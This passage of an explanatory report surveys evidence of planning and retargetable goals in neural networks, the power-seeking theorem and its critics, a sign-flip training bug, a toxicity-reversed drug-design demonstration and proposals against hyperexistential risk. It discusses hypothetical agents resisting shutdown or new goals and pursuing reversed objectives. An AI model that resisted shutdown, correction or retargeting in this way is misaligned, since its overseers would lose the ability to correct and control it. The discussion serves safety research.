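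That experiment did change the target, but the target was a single word at the end of a line. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. When they steered the largest model towards a new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about 40% of the time, while it normally rhymes correctly about 60% of the time. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words had, so the model was doing little planning backwards from its target.

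The models did better on shorter tasks. Before writing "an accountant", for example, the 14-billion-parameter model used a feature for "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for different tasks and call the resulting abilities "piecemeal". A general-purpose search would use the same mechanism for many kinds of goal.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models, based on steering in rhyming and question-answering tasks. But a model's activations may contain information about a future word that the model never uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This made Gemma-3-27B produce the other rhyme up to 63% of the time,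 but it had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an agent's goal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with about 20 billion weights, to move to a goal square on a grid, and found a rough map of the grid in its activations, including the goal's approximate position. They then tried to move the goal or the agent on this map. The model's choices did not change when they edited one layer at a time, only when they edited every layer at once. Replacing the activations in every layer is close to showing the model a different grid, so the experiment did not find a single place where the model stores the goal.

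The model's behaviour also suggests a mixture of goals and habits. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, perhaps because keys are usually useful in games.

### Search or a bundle of heuristics?

A network could do all this with many learned rules of thumb and no general search. The post *Searching for Search*, from researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives reasons to expect this in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Some of these reasons, such as the amount of computation needed to compare plans, also came up in the debate over Wentworth's proposal. Another reason is that a transformer cannot run the same layer twice while producing a word. If a search needed to judge ten positions one after another, the network would have to learn the same judging procedure separately in several layers.

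The Sokoban network avoids this problem by running its three layers three times before every move, so its success at planning is weak evidence about transformers. Leela's network is better evidence because it is a transformer and still looks ahead.

*Searching for Search* also warns that researchers could miss a search that works differently from the ones people program. For example, a network might look for constraints that every good plan must satisfy, without representing a complete plan. Simple probes can miss information too. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, Arghal and colleagues' linear probe identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, whereas a more flexible probe identified 75.7%. The Craftax project used only linear probes, so it could have missed goals that the agent stored in a more complicated form.

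The evidence so far fits a mixture. Some networks plan, but their planning is often specialised, and other habits can override it.

### What would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would need a new goal, a long task and a fair measure of competence. Researchers could train an agent in a varied world and use its familiar goals to find which part of the network represents its current goal. They would then pick an unfamiliar goal at random, such as placing a torch in each corner of the map, and write it into that part of the network. The agent would need to understand torches and corners, but it should never have been rewarded for combining them like this. Fine-tuning it on the new goal would spoil the test, because the training could build new reflexes.

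The task should take hundreds of steps and include surprises. If the researchers removed a bridge halfway through, a planning agent should look for another way across, while an agent with only a reflex for placing torches would probably get stuck. The agent should also stop pursuing its old goal when it conflicts with the new one.

To measure competence, the researchers could compare the edited agent's success rate on its new tasks with the original's on familiar tasks of similar difficulty. If the original completed 80% of its tasks and the edited agent completed 78%, the edit would have preserved nearly all of the agent's skill. If the edited agent completed only 20%, much of the original's skill probably depended on its old goals. The researchers could also make random edits of the same size to see how much of the change came from disturbing the network.

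A language model would need one more check, because it can take a new goal from an instruction. The researchers could tell it to go to one place and edit its activations to try to send it to another. If it went to the second place, still found ways round obstacles and performed as well as it normally does, that would be strong evidence of a goal that others can replace. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have edited the wrong activations.

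## Is an easily retargeted agent dangerous without an attacker?

An easily retargeted agent could do harm even when nobody wants it to. Minor accidents already happen. For example, fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Two arguments suggest that more serious accidents are possible. The first relies on a 2022 theorem, which some people take to mean that capable agents will resist shutdown under most goals they could be given. The second is that a simple mistake, such as a misplaced minus sign, can make an agent work skilfully against its intended objective.

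### The power-seeking theorem

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give "retargetable" a technical meaning. For them it describes a whole procedure for making decisions, which may include training. The procedure takes in a setting θ, such as a list of rewards for different outcomes, and produces a probability for each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ, a fixed way of swapping the values in θ between outcomes, that turns every setting favouring A into one favouring B:

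if P(A | θ) > P(B | θ), then P(B | φ·θ) > P(A | φ·θ)

Often several permutations do this. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if n of them work and always lead to different settings, then for any starting θ:

number of rearrangements of θ favouring B ≥ n × number favouring A

In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player can die at once or survive to eat a cherry or an apple. The same arithmetic applies to an office robot that can shut down, stay on and sort the post, or stay on and water the plants. The robot always picks the future with the highest utility, and the three futures have utilities of 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

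| Shut down | Sort the post | Water the plants | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Sort the post |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Sort the post |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Water the plants |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Water the plants |

Shutting down is best in two rows and staying on is best in four. Swapping the values for shutting down and sorting in the first row gives the third row, and swapping the values for shutting down and watering gives the last row. The same two swaps turn the second row into the remaining two. Each row where shutting down is best therefore produces two where staying on is best, so n = 2.

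If k futures require the robot to stay on and there are no ties, staying on is best k times as often as shutting down. With ten jobs to choose from, the ratio is 10 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli apply this reasoning to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that starts in a single room. An agent that leaves the room can reach far more final screens than one that stays, because it can combine more rooms, scores and collections of items. An agent that aims for the final screen with the highest reward will therefore leave under most reward functions.

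Staying on counts as seeking power because of a definition from an earlier paper by Turner and other colleagues in 2021. They defined an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can achieve from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula leaves out. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the robot's futures last forever, its power is the average value of the best future open to it. Over the six rows, a robot that is shut down has a power of 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. A robot that is on and can choose either job has a power of (2 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 2.67.

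The 2021 paper covered only agents that choose perfectly. The 2022 theorem also covers agents that learn by trial and error and an agent that picks a future at random. The random agent meets the definition of "retargetable" because it never favours shutdown, so it has no setting that a permutation would have to change. It is not retargetable in the ordinary sense, since nobody could direct it at anything. The theorem does not apply to an agent that shuts down under every setting, because that agent does not meet the definition.

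Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, so rewards in other rooms can't affect what it learns. The later Go-Explore algorithm explores far more of the game, so it could learn many more objectives. Developers want training methods that work for many tasks, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that sufficiently advanced methods will produce agents that seek power in the real world under most reward functions. On this view, limited competence is the only thing keeping today's agents from doing this.

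### What the count leaves out

The theorem counts settings but gives no information about how likely each one is. The robot has a one-in-three chance of preferring shutdown only if all six rows are equally likely. In a 1,000-step game where an agent earns a reward only for quitting at one particular step, 900 of the possible reward functions favour carrying on at step 100 and only one favours quitting there. But a developer who wants the agent to quit at step 100 will choose that one.

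Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge they have not proved that anyone will build power-seeking AI. They also note that a trained agent may not pursue its training reward at all, because the reward only shapes the network during training.

Turner has since gone much further, calling it unrealistic to assume that people might specify any rearrangement of a utility function and describing both papers as irrelevant counting arguments. Turner now endorses a comparison with ordinary machine learning. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. A rule that gets those 992 right could give any answers to the rest, so nearly all such rules are useless on new problems. Someone who counted such rules would therefore expect the network to be unable to add, but networks trained this way do learn to add. Turner still worries about people misusing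 AI or having it run large projects on its own.

In a 2023 follow-up, Krakovna and Kramár tried to account for training by considering only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They concluded that the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This conclusion depends on simplifying assumptions, including that the agent has learned one of those goals.

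In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) makes several objections to the 2021 theorem and expects many of them to apply to its successors. One is that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent might not pursue it, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

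The theorem's definition of power is also much milder than the usual one. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales has a reason to put itself in a good position to do so. Thorstad points out that resistance to shutdown would explain why a hostile agent was hard to stop, but not why it became hostile. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

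Another objection is that the theorem's result depends on what counts as a separate outcome. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. In the office example, the robot might spend for ever counting sheep, goats, cows or pigs. With four harmless futures and two jobs, two-thirds of the rearrangements favour counting animals. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, developers could keep agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. But a sensible agent might treat all the animals as equivalent, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

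More goals probably depend on the difference between sorting post and watering plants than on the difference between sheep and goats. A defender could make this reply, but it relies on knowing which goals an agent is likely to have, which the theorem doesn't include.

Thorstad also argues that rearranging the values an agent assigns to its options reveals little about the actual agent. A person who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 was not close to having those values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

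This reply depends on the agent having learned reasonable values. As evidence that AI can learn them, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to experiment on to cure cancer quickly, and it refused. One answer in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent would act during a long task. The values may also not last, since fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can change its behaviour in situations well outside those examples.

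The 2021 result about actions also compares two choices only when each leads to states the agent can't reach any other way. Switching a robot off at night and on again in the morning doesn't close off its futures, so the argument that the robot would resist shutdown is much weaker in that case.

### Does the theorem apply to a goal someone chooses?

The theorem gives no probability for the one setting a person picks by writing a short goal specification. If an operator tells an agent to pay an invoice and then stop, the goal favours stopping, even if many other goals would not. The size of the specification doesn't change this. An operator can use a goal vector to make a humanoid robot sit down as easily as to make it walk.

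The theorem is more relevant when the operator hasn't thought about shutdown. The goal "Deliver as many parcels as possible" favours staying on, because an agent that is off delivers nothing. An agent capable of foreseeing and preventing a shutdown could therefore resist one without being asked to. Being easy to retarget is a safety feature only while the agent allows it, and this agent might also resist a new goal, such as tidying the depot, because it would then deliver fewer parcels.

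How often this would happen depends on the goals people actually write. Among 1,000 operators, 990 might set tasks with a clear end and 10 might set open-ended ones, or the reverse. Counting rearrangements can't show which is true, but surveying the instructions and testing the agents could.

A short specification also leaves out much of how an agent should behave, and the model's earlier training fills the gaps. A language model that has learned to accept interruptions may stop when asked, even if its instruction doesn't mention stopping. This protection comes from its training, so anything that damages what the model learned could remove it.

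### When the sign is wrong

A reversed objective is a much more specific accident than a badly chosen one. An operator can cause it by putting a minus sign in front of a goal vector or a task vector, but it can also happen during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a case at OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. People chose the best of four continuations of each passage, and a second network learned from their choices to give each continuation a reward, r.

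High rewards alone can lead a model to write nonsense that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model's style of writing, with a number β setting its strength. The best possible model under this arrangement follows a simple rule:

new probability of a text ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

A bug introduced during a code reorganisation reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The penalty's sign was apparently reversed twice, so the penalty still kept the text natural while the model sought the lowest rewards it could get.

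The raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the opening passage was. Some made-up numbers, with β = 1, show how this can happen.

| Kind of text | Original share | Reward | Share after correct training | Share with the reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 30% | 1 | 54% | 5% |
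| Neutral | 69% | 0 | 46% | 30% |
| Explicit | 1% | −5 | Under 0.01% | 65% |
| Gibberish | Almost none | 0 | Almost none | Almost none |

Explicit text goes from the rarest kind of readable text to the most common because it had by far the strongest rating. Gibberish is rare in both cases because the original model almost never wrote it. Unlike most bugs, this one left the model's ability to write intact and changed only what the model used it for.

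The researchers were asleep during the training run and found the problem after training had finished. They suggest a remedy modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker stop the production line. With such a mechanism, any of the people rating the texts could have stopped the training.

This case shows that a system can accidentally end up competently pursuing the opposite of its intended goal, but the only harm was some unpleasant text. The error would also have been easy to notice in even a brief test. An error in only part of an objective could be much harder to notice. For example, a warehouse robot might earn 1 point for each parcel it delivers and lose 50 for each person it hits. If a bug turned that penalty into a reward, the robot would behave as intended in an empty test hall but might start chasing people once it worked around them. Before training or running the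 robot, developers could catch the bug by using the objective to score a few situations they already know how to rank, such as a delivery with an injury and one without.

### A deliberate reversal in drug design

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reversed an objective on purpose. In 2020 they were invited to speak at a Swiss conference about threats from chemical and biological weapons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, prepared for it. Their software generates possible drugs and normally uses toxicity predictions to avoid harmful ones, but they changed it to seek toxicity.

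The software produced 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours on an ordinary computer from 2015. They included known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules, some of which the software rated as more toxic than an existing nerve agent. Urbina said the work had felt no different from the company's usual search for drugs. The researchers made and tested none of the molecules, and they decided against even narrowing the list by computer. They published their account in 2022 as a warning.

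*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, distinguishes how easily the software can be redirected from how dangerous the resulting molecules are. The demonstration showed that the software is easy to redirect, but it did not establish that the molecules are dangerous. The software's predictions are a poor guide to that danger, because a search for the highest predicted toxicity tends to pick out molecules whose toxicity the software overestimates. The known weapons on the list show that the search was moving toward toxic molecules, but a weapon-maker could already have looked those up.

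Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that things that look possible in theory have repeatedly failed in practice. The conference's organisers took a similar view. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, describe the work as a wake-up call but point out that anyone who wanted a chemical weapon would find it easier to make a known one. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

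The software only proposed molecules and could not act on them, so it was not an agent. But its designers had given it a detailed measure of harm so that it could avoid harmful molecules, and the same measure worked as a target for finding them. This resembles the alignment paradox West and Aydin describe.

### Keeping a design far from the worst outcomes

The same reasoning leads to a proposal about much more powerful systems. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that developers should keep an AI's design far from any design that would seek a fate worse than death, meaning an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone. Yudkowsky calls a risk that could lead to such a fate a hyperexistential risk.

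An AI with a complete and exact description of human values, V, would violate this principle. Flipping one sign would make it pursue −V, and therefore whatever people would hate most. An extortionist could also use the description to find the threat that would work best on the AI.

Most powerful AIs would not be so close to causing fates worse than death. An AI that pursues an arbitrary goal might kill everyone because people are in its way, but it would have no reason to keep them alive and suffering. Yudkowsky thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is inevitably close to one that could destroy it, so developers can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. Far fewer possible AIs would cause fates worse than death, so it is more realistic to stay well away from those.

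An obvious safeguard is to add a decoy by giving the AI the utility function U = V + W, where W rates some harmless event as the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. The table uses made-up values to show what happens if a sign changes.

| Outcome | V | W | V + W | −(V + W) | −V + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | **100** | −100 | −100 |
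| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fate worse than death | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | **100** |
| Everyone dies and the AI makes the papers | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | **1,000** | −1,000 |

*The AI pursues the outcome with the value in bold.*

If an error reverses the whole function, the AI fills the universe with pieces of paper, which is still a catastrophe but no worse than extinction. If the error reverses only V, the decoy doesn't help.

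Yudkowsky identifies another fault, which is that a working AI would have a reason to remove W when it designed its successor. The AI would want to prevent anyone from making the papers, and would realise that the only reason anyone might make them is that W penalises them. A possible fix is to penalise an event that would sometimes happen anyway, and to keep the penalty small enough that the AI doesn't spend all its effort preventing it.

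Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of the AI's goal. Under his approach, early systems would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that their operators had not approved. If such a system learned from labelled examples, people would label both death and anything worse as "bad". Reversing the sign of the goal would make the AI seek bad outcomes, but the goal would not single out the worst of them.

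However, such a system could not help with choices between bad outcomes. For example, a medical agent that gave death and lasting agony the same label could not weigh a painful treatment against a peaceful death. The principle also rules out teaching an early system all human values, which is one of the more ambitious hopes for alignment.

Others doubt that the danger is large enough to justify guarding against it. A commenter in the online discussion *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* argues that programmers already know about sign errors and look for them. For a sign error to cause such a catastrophe, nearly everything else would also have to be right, including the AI's description of human values and its ability to pursue goals. If the description were poor, the reversed AI would probably just use people as raw material. The commenter puts the probability of such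 a catastrophe near zero.

Somebody replied that OpenAI's bug had been this kind of sign error. The commenter answered that the model was far from perfect and its output was nowhere near the worst possible. Others expected more sign errors but thought routine checks would catch them before a reversed system gained control of anything important. One worried that asking developers to guard against such an unlikely disaster would make them less willing to listen to other warnings about AI.

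The commenter's argument is strongest for systems as crude as the one in 2019. It weakens as AI improves, because a better grasp of human values and more skill at pursuing goals would remove two of the obstacles to a catastrophic reversal. But developers also have more reason to check a system they plan to trust with important decisions, and testing for a reversed sign takes very little work compared with redesigning the system.

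Large language models make the proposal harder to carry out. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 about an AI whose designers could decide what it learned about human values, but a model trained on much of the internet has already learned a great deal about what people fear. Developers can keep that knowledge out of a goal specification, but a short specification could still refer to it. Removing the knowledge from the model would mean filtering much of history, medicine and fiction out of its training data, which would make the model worse at recognising suffering and helping to prevent it.
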